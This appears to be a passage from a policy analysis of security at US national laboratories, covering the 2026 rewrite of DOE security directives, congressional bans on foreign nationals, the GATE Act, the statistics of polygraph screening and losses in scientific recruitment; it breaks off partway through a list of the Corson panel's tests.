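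The contractor's influence is hard to separate from other factors in these cases. Los Alamos has many more scientists and classified documents than Y-12, where the main danger is an attack on nuclear material. Most Los Alamos employees stayed through both changes of contractor, while the federal rules and overseers changed. The public also hears only about failures that somebody discovers. Police found the Los Alamos documents by luck, and a laboratory that never discovered such a loss would appear to have a better record.

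Serious security failures happened under both universities and private companies, so private companies are not reliably more secure. There is too little evidence to rank the two. Known faults repeatedly went unfixed, at Los Alamos in the 1990s and at Y-12 in 2012, which points more clearly to a failure by the people responsible for making the contractor act.

### The laboratories' complaint and the rewrite of 2026

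The laboratories have long argued that the government supervises them too much and in the wrong way. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, blamed detailed federal control for waste at the laboratories. A former department official told Freedberg that headquarters had no chance of controlling the laboratories and perhaps should not want to. On this view, the government hires a contractor for its expertise and loses that benefit when officials write detailed rules for the contractor's staff. Complying with the rules also takes time that a security office could spend on its most serious risks.

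The Rudman panel gave this argument some support. It judged federal employees more harshly than contractors, and it recognized that officials with only a general knowledge of the science would struggle to weigh the risks of an international exchange. However, inspectors in 1999 found too little direction in some areas. The department had never set minimum standards for computer passwords, so the laboratories made their own rules. Some systems had no passwords, and on others users chose common names only a few characters long. A national rule would have closed this obvious gap and imposed only a modest burden.

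Y-12 is a more serious problem for the laboratories' argument because federal officials there saw the fault and did not act. Giving a contractor more freedom works only if somebody checks the results and can still intervene.

In August 2026 the Department of Energy accepted much of the laboratories' argument. Its *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) announced that officials, working with laboratory leaders and other experts, had prepared a rewrite of the directives that govern daily work at the sites. The department promised to remove unnecessary requirements while keeping strict standards for safety and security, and cited three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others. ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) reports that the project was previously called Project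 Velocity.

The first phase covered about 58 directives, 34 of them in a single laboratory's contract, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). In a later letter, senators counted 46 directives revised and four cancelled. The totals may differ because one new order can replace several old ones.

Order 470.7 shows that the rewrite affects security. It replaces eight security orders on subjects including physical protection, guard forces, classified information and the tracking of nuclear material. Its stated aim is to replace "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" with protection suited to the risks at each site. The same day, the Department of Energy also reissued its order *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), which covers weapon data in two especially sensitive categories.

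The rules most relevant to foreign scientists are in separate orders on foreign access, security clearances and insider threats. Order 470.7 refers to those orders instead of replacing them, so it does not relax the checks on a visitor from China.

The change mostly affects who decides how much protection is enough. Weapons sites must still start from the department's common description of the attackers they should be able to resist. Other sites decide for themselves which attackers are likely and how much risk to accept, subject to a federal official's approval. The detailed performance requirements go into each contract. A physics laboratory with no nuclear material can therefore drop precautions that made sense only at a weapons plant, which seems a clear improvement.

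The risk is in how officials will judge the results. Contractors must show that they have met defined outcomes and must regularly assess their own performance. That can work for guards, whom inspectors can test with a mock attack, but it works less well for secrets, because a laboratory that has lost a document without noticing will report the same result as one that has lost nothing. Detailed rules at least let an inspector find an open computer port before anybody uses it.

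Penalties may also become harder to impose. The new order keeps the fines under section 234B and makes approved site plans enforceable, but the department must still prove that the contractor broke a requirement. A violation is much easier to prove when the plan tells staff to disable unused ports than when it promises an acceptable level of risk. The effect on security will therefore depend on what federal officials require in each plan before they approve it.

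On 20 November 2026, senators wrote to the department's acting inspector general to request an investigation of the rewrite (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They wanted to know whether contractors had proposed or drafted the new wording, and whether it would weaken the government's power to supervise them. The senators were mainly concerned about worker safety, accident reporting and cost. The letter did not mention Order 470.7 or the protection of classified information.

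## What happens when whole nationalities are barred?

Congress has twice barred citizens of particular countries from the weapons laboratories instead of relying on case-by-case vetting. The first ban lasted about eleven months, from November 1999 to October 2000. The second took effect in April 2025 and has no end date. Some members of Congress now want a similar ban at all 17 national laboratories.

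### The moratorium of 1999

Senator Richard Shelby, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the first bill on 27 April 1999, the month after Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee. Its main clause barred citizens of every country on the sensitive countries list from the three weapons laboratories, according to AIP's *Bill Introduced to Prohibit Visits by Some Scientists to Three DOE Labs* (1999). The list then included India, Israel and Taiwan as well as China and Russia. The Secretary of Energy could exempt a named person whose admission was necessary for national security, after giving Congress ten days' notice.

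Shelby accepted that people might find this "draconian". But he said his committee had spent years paying for improvements and ordering reviews without getting the department to act, and that the latest reforms might take years more. He wanted to keep the visitors out until those reforms were complete. His committee approved a moratorium in early May. The House Science Committee adopted a similar one that would end once the department had certain safeguards in place, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (1999).

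Energy Secretary Bill Richardson fought these proposals. On 12 May, the day after he announced a large package of security reforms, he told the governing board of the National Research Council that a moratorium would make the country less safe. AIP's *Energy Secretary Richardson on Securing the National Labs* (1999) reproduces much of the speech. Like the National Academies, Richardson argued that isolation would hurt both weapons science and recruitment. He added the example of computer codes on the structure of atoms. Physicists at foreign universities had written some of the best of these codes, and hundreds of scientists around the world were testing and improving them. American weapons scientists then adapted the open codes for classified work.

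The example shows that weapons work draws on foreign research, but it is a weaker argument against a ban on visits. Scientists at Los Alamos could obtain an unclassified code without hosting the people who wrote it, although asking them how it worked would be harder.

Richardson also warned that work the laboratories were doing abroad would "grind to a halt". Their staff were helping Russia secure hundreds of tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and were stabilising spent nuclear fuel in North Korea. He added that China, Russia and India might respond by ending US access to their laboratories.

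Congress passed a moratorium anyway in the defence act for fiscal 2000, and it went further than Shelby's one sentence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000), it covered agents of the listed countries as well as their citizens. It also prohibited them from contacting the laboratories' scientists and using the laboratories' computers, including unclassified ones.

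The department approved what the Arms Control Association called a limited number of waivers. The association, which favours such scientific contact, reported that the ban disrupted normal dealings with foreign scientists and harmed cooperation between laboratories. This partly supports Richardson's warning, although he had predicted a complete halt.

Under the law, the ban would end 45 days after the directors of the FBI and the CIA and the department's counterintelligence chief certified that the visitor programmes met a list of security requirements. Richardson sent Congress the three certifications on 28 August 2000, and the laboratories could admit these visitors again from 12 October.

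The terms for ending the moratorium gave the department a strong reason to finish its reforms. Some of its counterintelligence reforms were still unfinished in October 1999, but ten months later the FBI and the CIA were willing to vouch for its visitor programmes. The moratorium was only part of the reason, because Richardson had started the reforms before it began. Its direct effect on espionage is unknown. The main security failure of those months, the loss of two hard drives at Los Alamos, involved classified equipment that foreign visitors were never allowed to use.

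### The ban of 2025

Congress returned to the idea in 2024, when the House put a ban on Chinese and Russian citizens at the weapons laboratories and plants into its defence bill for fiscal 2025. The Biden White House objected that the sites already screened their visitors. It also said a ban would severely limit American contact with Chinese and Russian experts on stopping the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024).

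The Senate Intelligence Committee went further and voted unanimously for a bill that would have barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all the national laboratories unless they had a green card (Ambrose, 2024, *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia from Accessing DOE Labs*). The Department of Energy said this would have "a significant impact" on its laboratories.

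As a compromise, section 3112 of the final act added Iran and North Korea to the House's two countries but left out Cuba and the civilian laboratories. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) noted that Congress instead updated the screening process for all 17 laboratories. Legislators also explained that the department could divide facilities used for both weapons work and basic research, such as the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's fusion laser. The ban would then apply only in the parts that directly support the nuclear weapons agency.

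The law's exceptions also address some of the White House's objection. Besides US citizens and permanent residents, the department may admit people involved in an inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It may also admit people to exchange information on proliferation or terrorism under a treaty or other binding agreement. An informal meeting with a Chinese arms control expert would probably not qualify.

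On 18 December 2025 Congress moved the ban into title 10 of the federal code, which covers the armed forces, as section 6222. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* contains no expiry date and no conditions for lifting the ban. In 2000 the department could regain its visitors by improving security, but now, however well it screens them, the ban will stay until Congress changes the law.

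Waivers are therefore the only flexible part of the ban, and its strictness in practice depends on how many the department grants. The Secretary must certify each one to Congress, but the law does not require the department to publish the certifications or a total. Congress is thus much better placed than the public to know how often the department grants them.

### The push to cover all 17 laboratories

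Senator Tom Cotton, now chairman of the Intelligence Committee, and a group of fellow Republicans began the next campaign with a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, which MeriTalk dates to 13 January 2026. They asked him to deny Chinese nationals access to any laboratory's site, information or technology. They were worried about the Genesis Mission, a federal project launched in November 2025 to build a shared AI and supercomputing platform at the laboratories.

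The senators said in their letter that the Department of Energy had approved access for about 3,200 Chinese nationals in fiscal 2024, not counting permanent residents (Office of Senator James Lankford, *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*). The fiscal 2025 figures for visits, assignments, employees and user facilities come from the second letter, which Cotton and Senator Mike Lee sent on 23 June.

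The 1,900 visits and 1,300 assignments in the June letter also add up to about 3,200. If the two totals measure the same thing, the number hardly changed after the weapons laboratories closed to Chinese citizens in April 2025. That would be unsurprising, since the ban covered less than half of fiscal 2025 and never applied to the civilian laboratories. But the senators did not explain how the two counts relate, so the match may be a coincidence.

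Cotton's preferred remedy is the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act, or GATE Act. He introduced it with five other Republicans on 11 March 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act* (2025), and the Senate sent it to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Han's *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears* reports that Paul Dabbar, the department's Under Secretary for Science in President Trump's first term, recommended a default ban on Chinese nationals, with waivers, at a hearing of that committee. The bill has not come out of committee. In *Cotton, Lee to Wright* (2026), the Office of Senator Tom Cotton blamed the committee's Democrats for blocking it.

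Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on 13 August 2026. AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no action since. Kredo expected broad support from both parties. The unanimous committee vote of 2024 makes that plausible, but the bill's record so far does not show it.

The House text, in a July draft published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), differs from the existing ban in more than the number of laboratories:

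| | Ban in force since April 2025 | House GATE Act, July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Areas supporting the nuclear weapons agency at weapons laboratories, weapons plants and naval propulsion sites | All 17 national laboratories |
| People | Citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Nationals of the same four countries and Cuba |
| Permanent residents | Exempt | Exempt |
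| Public areas | Exempt | No exemption |
| Nuclear inspectors and treaty exchanges | Exempt | No exemption, so they would need a waiver |
| Test for a waiver | Admission serves national security, with no access to classified information and no unreported military or intelligence ties | Benefits to the United States outweigh the security and economic risks |
| Notice to Congress | At least 30 days before entry | Within 30 days after the waiver |

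The bill would cover many more people but make exceptions easier to get. A Chinese fusion researcher whose work is useful but has nothing to do with national security could qualify for a waiver under the GATE Act, though probably not under the existing law. The Secretary would have to consult the department's counterintelligence office and a senior FBI official before granting a waiver, so a large number of requests would create a new queue for vetting.

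The draft would also take effect on the day it became law, so people who already had approval would lose access at once. The weapons laboratories, by contrast, had about four months to prepare for the 2025 ban. The senators have not said how many of the 2,100 Chinese employees they cited in their June letter hold green cards, so it is unclear how many would have to stop work.

In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a different kind of restriction, a bill that would deny national laboratories money from the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, unless they refuse entry to foreigners from countries of concern such as China, Russia and Iran. Each laboratory would have to decide whether to comply. One that does a lot of intelligence work would have to choose between that money and its Chinese researchers, while one that gets no such money could ignore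 the rule. Outsiders can't calculate how much a laboratory would lose by refusing, because the details of the intelligence budget are secret.

The Senate's bill has no matching clause, judging by the section summary in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which Cotton himself submitted as chairman. Congress could still adopt the House clause, since it tends to fold all or part of the intelligence bill into the annual defence act, as CyberScoop noted.

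The House passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027 by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after a vote to open debate on the Senate's version failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate text was still only a committee version in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke compared the two bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

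### The case for exclusion

In their June letter, Cotton and Lee relied on China's National Intelligence Law, which they read as requiring every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to cooperate with Chinese intelligence services on demand. If they are right, a visitor's honesty offers limited protection. A background check looks for existing ties, but a scientist who has none could still receive a demand later. Chinese police could put pressure on a scientist in the United States by visiting the scientist's parents in China.

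This is the best reason for a rule based on nationality, because it concerns a risk that vetting an individual can't measure. But the law shows only what the Chinese government may demand, not how often it makes such demands of laboratory scientists or how many comply. Peter Lee, an American citizen, appears to have talked because he wanted to help and impress Chinese colleagues.

The argument also applies to more people than the GATE Act does. The bill would exempt a Chinese citizen with a green card, who has the same legal duty to Beijing and may have the same relatives at risk. The sponsors may believe that someone who has settled in the United States is less likely to give in to pressure. That is reasonable, but it means judging people by their circumstances, as vetting does.

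In January the senators also said that more Chinese nationals were coming than the department's counterintelligence office could vet, and that vetting would probably miss China's connections with scientists because China hides them.

The history of the 1980s and 1990s supports the first point, although the senators gave no figures for the current backlog. Since the order of March 2026, however, Chinese visitors have had to wait when staff are short, instead of getting in unchecked. Extra time does not address the second point, because a check can find only what an agency already knows.

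A ban would also reduce how much know-how leaves the laboratories legally, as when scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went on to do military research in China. Classification, locked doors and criminal law do not prevent such losses.

### The case against it

The Biden administration's main defence, that the laboratories already screened their visitors, is stronger now that the checks have to come first. But it still depends on how well the laboratories apply the rules, which they often ignored in the 1980s.

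A more persuasive objection to a ban on foreign nationals is that a foreign intelligence service can use American citizens instead, and needs a cleared employee to get a warhead design. A ban would not have removed the American suspects in the main public cases since Fuchs.

The objection is weaker for unclassified know-how, which a visiting researcher can take home without risking prison. Turning away the visitor would make that know-how harder to get, even if the service could still recruit citizens.

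Most of the talent lost would come from the civilian laboratories, where a ban would remove people already doing useful work. Foreign-born workers hold 19 percent of American jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, according to National Science Foundation figures cited by Han. That figure includes naturalised citizens and people from every country, so it greatly overstates the loss from a ban on five nationalities. The 2,100 Chinese nationals on laboratory payrolls are a better starting point for an estimate, though some would be exempt.

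Some of those who lost their posts would probably go back to China. When Cotton introduced the GATE Act, Lee complained that hostile governments were "luring away top scientists" from the laboratories, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. A ban would stop new recruits from learning at the laboratories, but it would make it easier for those governments to recruit the people just dismissed. Barring new applicants but keeping current staff would avoid some of this harm. The July draft instead cuts off people with existing approval on the first day.

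Richardson's point about reciprocity depends on what the United States gets in return. In 1999 American staff were working at Russian nuclear sites, and losing access to those sites would have been a serious setback. If American scientists now get little useful access to Chinese laboratories, they would lose little from a Chinese ban in response. The argument is strongest for arms control, where the law already makes an exception for inspections.

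### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

The two sides use different counts of the people involved. The figure in the January letter was about 3,200 Chinese nationals approved in one year. The figure from Senator Joni Ernst's office, which Kredo repeated from the New York Post, was 28,028 over three years, or about 9,300 a year. Kredo's article describes the 28,028 both as trips and as people, so repeat visits may explain much of the gap. The department could settle the question by publishing the number of individuals from each country, broken down by laboratory, type of access and green card status.

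It could also report how the 2025 ban has worked. The weapons laboratories know how many people lost access, how many of them they replaced, which projects stopped and how many waivers they requested. This information would test the claim that a ban ruins research.

Evidence on the benefits is harder to get. If no visitor steals anything in the next five years, the ban may have prevented a theft, or no visitor may have been going to steal anything anyway. The intelligence agencies may know how often China pressures scientists abroad, and even a rough public estimate would help Congress judge the argument about the intelligence law.

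Better figures would not settle which side has to prove its case. Shelby said in 1999 that Congress should "err on the side of caution" because the stakes were too high. On that view, visitors should stay out until somebody shows that the visits are safe. Richardson thought cooperation was in the national interest as long as the laboratories secured their classified areas, so anyone who wanted to stop it would have to show that security had failed. Nobody has publicly shown that a visitor took a warhead design, but poor records make it impossible to rule out, so much of the argument depends on who has the burden of proof.

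People also disagree about fairness. A ban turns away many honest scientists because of their citizenship to stop a few dishonest ones. Even if they agreed that one Chinese researcher in a thousand would pass on something harmful, they could still disagree about whether that justified excluding the other 999. The answer might reasonably vary with the work, since a leak about warhead design could do far more damage than one about battery chemistry.

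Finally, the two sides differ over whether China's progress in ordinary science is itself a loss to the United States. Cotton and Lee described China as the main American competitor in research and treated Chinese participation across the laboratories as a danger. For them, an unclassified experiment at Oak Ridge that trains a Chinese chemist harms the United States even if no secrets leak. The National Academies' committee was more willing to let other countries benefit from open research, because it expected the United States to make use of new ideas first. Whether that expectation is right is partly a question of fact, and the committee formed it in 1999, when China was much further behind.

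## Does screening staff catch spies, and what does tightening cost the science?

A ban on foreign visitors does not affect the people who already have access to secrets, nearly all of whom are American citizens with security clearances. In 1999 the Department of Energy began screening some of these employees with polygraph tests. The programme grew quickly despite protests from laboratory scientists. The department cut it back in 2006, after the National Research Council found that the test was too inaccurate to pick out a few spies among thousands of loyal staff.

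### The polygraph arrives at the laboratories

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer yes-or-no questions. The examiner compares reactions to the important questions with reactions to control questions, and infers deception if the reactions to the important questions are stronger.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes how the department ran its polygraph test. The examiner first went through every question with the employee, then attached two tubes around the torso, plates on two fingers and a blood pressure cuff. The questions asked about spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unauthorised foreign contacts and damage to government systems. A session took about two and a half hours if it raised no problems. Employees could refuse the test, but the department could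 then keep them out of the job that required it.

The department had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents, but it only began screening staff with them in March 1999. The number of people covered then changed several times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

| Date | Decision | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts screening | About 800 |
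| August 1999 | The department proposes to test more contractor employees | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress makes testing compulsory and widens it | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson says a smaller programme is enough | 800, if Congress agrees |
| 2000 | Congress widens the programme again | Potentially more than 20,000 |
| September 2003 | The department's deputy secretary proposes a cut | About 4,500, plus random tests |
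| October 2006 | The department ends general screening | 2,000 to 2,500 expected tests in 2006–2007 |

Laboratory staff objected to polygraph testing from the start. The Department of Energy's *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999) responded to 105 written comments and 87 speakers at public hearings. Many argued that the test had no scientific basis, that good scientists would leave or that the department was treating loyal employees as suspects. The department replied that it could no longer drop the programme because Congress had made it compulsory during the comment period.

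A group of senior scientists at Sandia predicted that polygraph testing would probably make the country less secure, in a study listed by the Federation of American Scientists. Daukantas's *Energy labs tighten up* reports that 466 workers at the weapons laboratories signed an online petition organised by an employee group at Livermore. That is equal to less than 4 percent of the 13,000 people Congress wanted to test, so the petition shows that some staff felt strongly, but not that most did.

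The Redmond panel, a group of experts that reviewed the laboratories' counterintelligence for the House Intelligence Committee in 2000, provides better evidence of widespread hostility to polygraphs. The panel called them an essential part of the programme, but still found that many laboratory employees viewed them very negatively.

In 2001 Congress told the department to write new rules that took account of the National Research Council's study, which was still in progress. Even after the study came out, the department at first proposed to keep the existing programme. It changed course after senators of both parties and many of its own staff objected.

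Under the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), people in the most sensitive jobs have their security files reviewed when they apply and every five years afterwards. They take a polygraph only if the review raises concerns about foreign ties, another agency requires the test, the department selects them at random or investigators are looking into a specific incident. No one can lose a job or access to secrets solely because of a failed test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered persons subject to a CI evaluation and polygraph* still provided for these reviews in July 2026.

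### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council imagined using a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 to screen 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.90, a randomly chosen liar would score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten. The council thought real screening tests were less accurate than this.

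Whoever runs the test must decide how strong a reaction counts as a failure. A strict threshold catches most of the spies but also fails more innocent people than a lenient one, which clears most of them.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

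At the strict threshold, 80 percent of spies and about 16 percent of innocent people fail the test. Among 10 spies and 9,990 innocent employees, 8 spies and about 1,600 innocent people fail, so about 199 of every 200 people who fail are innocent.

The lenient threshold fails only 41 people, 2 of them spies, or about one in 20. Investigators could manage that number, but the other eight spies would keep their access. At this threshold the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but declaring everyone innocent without testing anyone would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

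Passing the lenient test only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245 (8 of the 9,959 who pass). The National Research Council was worried because counterintelligence officials in several agencies seemed to believe that passing cleared a person of suspicion. An agency that believes this may relax other precautions that would have worked better.

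The number of innocent people accused for each spy caught depends on two things:

(share of innocent people who fail ÷ share of spies who fail) × innocent people per spy

At the strict threshold, the test flags about 200 innocent people for every spy it catches. That figure is (0.16 ÷ 0.80) × 999, where 999 is the number of innocent employees per spy. In a criminal investigation where half the suspects are guilty, there is only one innocent person per guilty one, so the same test flags one innocent person for every five guilty people it catches. A test can therefore be nearly useless for screening a large staff even if it helps detectives.

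The same arithmetic applies to a background check, to software that flags unusual downloads or to an AI company's vetting of its engineers. If 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, a screen that catches 80 percent of spies will find 8. If it also flags more than 8 of the 9,990 innocent employees, most of its suspects will be innocent. If one employee in 10,000 is a spy, the polygraph at its strict threshold would flag about 2,000 innocent people for each spy it caught.

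Real polygraph results would probably be worse than these. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, most of them mock crimes, in which people know exactly what they are lying about. Screening questions are vaguer, so an honest scientist who once said slightly too much at a conference may not know whether that counts as unauthorised disclosure. A trained spy may also have practised controlling the reactions that the machine records.

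Screening works better for more common offences. The committee thought careless disclosures of classified information, such as telling a spouse, were probably far more common than espionage. A test for such disclosures would flag fewer innocent people for each offender it found, but it might also prevent less damage.

### The case for testing anyway

Deputy Energy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow accepted much of this criticism but still wanted to keep some screening. In testimony published in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003), he compared a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip. Many tips are wrong, and investigators check them without treating them as proof.

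This argument has some support, because people who fail at the strict threshold are about five times as likely to be spies as the average employee. The National Research Council agreed that if agencies screened with polygraphs at all, they should use a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but a security office has no such test for disloyalty, so it has to investigate the people it flags. With 20,000 employees, the strict threshold would flag about 3,200 people, about 16 of them spies if spies were as common as in the example. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, according to a commission on FBI security that the National Research Council cites. Some of the officers were in effect suspended for years, which devastated morale.

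Agencies can avoid such backlogs by choosing a lenient threshold, as many seem to have done. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department tests, about 3 percent of people either reacted strongly or disclosed something substantive. The committee thought the Energy Department's programme also seemed lenient, because few of its tests showed a significant reaction. A programme that fails so few people would miss most spies who did not confess.

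Supporters therefore rely more on confession and fear of discovery than on the machine's accuracy. McSlarrow told the senators that screening at other agencies had led people to admit giving secrets to foreign intelligence services, hiding contacts with foreign officers or planning to spy. He said it had also exposed job applicants sent by foreign governments. These are serious results, and Peter Lee's admissions in interviews revealed what years of FBI investigation had not. But McSlarrow did not say how many admissions there were, how many people the agencies had tested or whether ordinary interviews would have produced the same confessions.

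Fear of the test may also discourage people from spying. The National Research Council considered this likely but found very little research on it. Random tests probably deter more than a test every five years, because employees can't prepare for a date they don't know. McSlarrow therefore proposed random tests for a group of about 6,000 employees, and the 2006 rule kept random testing.

The psychologist William Iacono pointed out a weakness in deterrence to senators. In his testimony, *Polygraph Screening of Federal Employees and Job Applicants* (2001), he argued that people confess only if they believe the test works. Weapons scientists are among the people most likely to read the research and stop believing in the test. A well-trained spy has even more reason to find out how to pass it.

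Random testing of a small group seems the most defensible form of screening because it might deter some spying while putting far fewer innocent people under suspicion than broad testing would. The public evidence does not show that testing 20,000 people would have prevented more spying than testing 2,000.

### Who stopped applying to Los Alamos?

The strongest early warnings about the harm tighter security could do to science came from the Los Alamos Fellows, a group of 72 distinguished scientists and engineers at the laboratory. Their case appears in Wilhelmy's *Report on Foreign National Involvement at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (1999), dated June, three months after Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee.

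The Fellows had good figures on how much Los Alamos depended on foreign applicants. Of the 340 people who applied for postdoctoral posts between December 1997 and February 1999, 53 percent were foreign nationals. About two in five of the foreign nationals came from sensitive countries. One advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher in nuclear materials attracted 24 applicants, none of them US citizens.

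The Fellows had less evidence of actual losses. In February 1999 the laboratory chose five people, all foreign nationals, for its most prestigious postdoctoral fellowships. Three declined, one each from Russia, China and India. The top two told their sponsors that they declined because of the situation at Los Alamos. This directly shows that the laboratory lost people it wanted, but five offers are too few to support a general estimate. The Fellows also did not say how many candidates usually declined, and scientists this good often have other offers.

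In November 1999 Los Alamos stopped hiring foreign nationals, though Richardson was willing to consider waivers. According to Daukantas, the moratorium had little effect on the hiring of postdoctoral researchers, since only 3 of the 56 applicants in December were foreign nationals. But the number may have been that small because the moratorium discouraged foreign nationals from applying.

| | December 1997 to February 1999 | December 1999 |
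|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral applicants | 340 | 56 |
| Foreign nationals among them | About 180 | 3 |
| Share | 53% | 5% |

If the earlier share had continued, about 30 of the 56 applicants would have been foreign nationals. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the two groups may not be comparable. The earlier figures averaged about 68 applicants a quarter, 32 of them US citizens, whereas 53 of the December applicants were not foreign nationals. Either many more Americans applied or the December count used a different basis. It may, for example, include only people whom a research group had already agreed to sponsor. The Fellows had reported that some of the best mentors were no longer recruiting foreign nationals, so the selection may have begun before anyone applied.

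The comparison is still the clearest numerical sign of a loss at Los Alamos in this period. But it shows the effect of a near-total hiring ban, so it is weak evidence about the effect of background checks or polygraphs.

### Did staff leave?

The Fellows predicted that severe restrictions would "almost certainly" drive away many of the laboratory's best American scientists too. They wrote that foreign staff were in a panic and many were looking for other jobs, even though their posts were probably safe. They gave no count of resignations to support either claim.

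A Chinese specialist in spectroscopy turned down a permanent post at Los Alamos for one at the University of Pennsylvania because of the uncertainty. A Russian physicist who studied turbulence wanted to stay at Los Alamos, but restrictions on laboratory funds prevented it, and he joined the University of New Mexico. Los Alamos lost both scientists, but they stayed in the United States, so a count of departures from the laboratories would overstate the loss to American science unless it also recorded where people went.

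At Livermore, Douglass Post, who led about 100 weapons scientists, said in early 2000 that he had recently lost five workers. One had waited 13 months for a security clearance and then left for Netscape, the internet company. Post blamed the departures on low morale, interruptions for security training, delays in clearances and competition from nearby Silicon Valley. Funding cuts had caused some of the clearance delays. Five departures from a group of about 100 may be normal, especially during an internet boom.

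David Cooper, who ran Livermore's computing directorate, said by contrast that his staff complained of feeling distrusted, but not of being unable to do their jobs. He thought people who came to Livermore understood the restrictions. Both managers were describing their own staff, and neither had figures for the whole laboratory.

The department answered the warnings about recruitment by pointing out that the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency used polygraphs and still hired excellent scientists. It also cited a March 1999 report that found recruitment problems at the laboratories before the polygraph programme could have caused them. That report is a good reason not to blame every vacancy on security.

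The comparison with intelligence agencies is weaker. Applicants to those agencies expect a polygraph, while the laboratories imposed one on people who had accepted their jobs without it. Some future weapons scientists also come to the laboratories for open research, before they have decided to do secret work. A polygraph might discourage them from moving into that work even if it had little effect on CIA recruitment.

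In 2002 a commission on science and security at the department, led by former deputy defence secretary John Hamre, concluded that polygraph screening had caused "severe morale problems". It recommended testing only people with access to the most sensitive information. The commission's judgement deserves more weight than the Fellows' because it had less reason to exaggerate, but low morale does not necessarily lead to resignations.

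### What figures would show the size of the loss?

The laboratories could measure much of this from their own personnel records. They would need the number of applicants, offers, acceptances and resignations for each year from about 1995 to 2010, broken down by citizenship, field and type of job. Counting everyone the same way throughout would remove the main doubt about the Los Alamos figures.

The polygraph programme also created a useful comparison, because it covered only some jobs at the same laboratory. If polygraphs drove people away, resignations should have risen more in the covered jobs after 1999 and fallen back after the 2006 cut. Silicon Valley salaries would have tempted both groups, so a difference between the groups would be better evidence than a rise in total resignations. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people in the covered jobs knew more secrets and may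 have had different opportunities elsewhere.

Researchers could compare the weapons laboratories with civilian ones that kept hiring foreign nationals. They could also track whether foreign nationals who declined an offer went to an American university, an American company or a laboratory abroad.

Even complete hiring records might not show the full loss. All five candidates at the top of Los Alamos's postdoctoral list in February 1999 were foreign nationals, so the laboratory might fill every postdoctoral post with Americans and still lose its first choices. To detect that, it would have to compare how the committee ranked the people it hired and the people it lost, and later compare their work.

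## Can strict secrecy in a few areas leave the rest open?

Several expert panels have proposed that the laboratories tightly guard a small, well-defined body of information and leave their other research open, to protect secrets without losing so many good scientists. The proposal predates the scandals of 1999 and comes from a dispute in the early 1980s about whether American universities were helping to arm the Soviet Union.

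### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, led a panel that studied the question for the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982), found that a lot of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that very little of it came through open science. The panel examined cases of serious loss and found no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Equipment sales, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries had done more harm.

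The panel argued for "security by accomplishment", in which the United States would stay ahead by inventing faster than an adversary could copy. Scientists invent faster when they can criticise and build on each other's work. In the early 1950s, for example, the free sharing of information about transistors helped give the country a large lead in electronics and computing. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union would also learn from open research, but it expected American industry and armed forces to use new ideas sooner. Soviet weapons designers were conservative and worked in such secrecy that they might not hear what Soviet scientists had learned.

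The panel was more worried about manufacturing know-how, which might let someone build a weapon in a way that published theory rarely does. People learn it through long hands-on work, so a visitor who joined a research team for an extended period was a greater danger than one who only saw the equipment.

The panel recommended no restrictions on university research unless the technology passed all of these tests:

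1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
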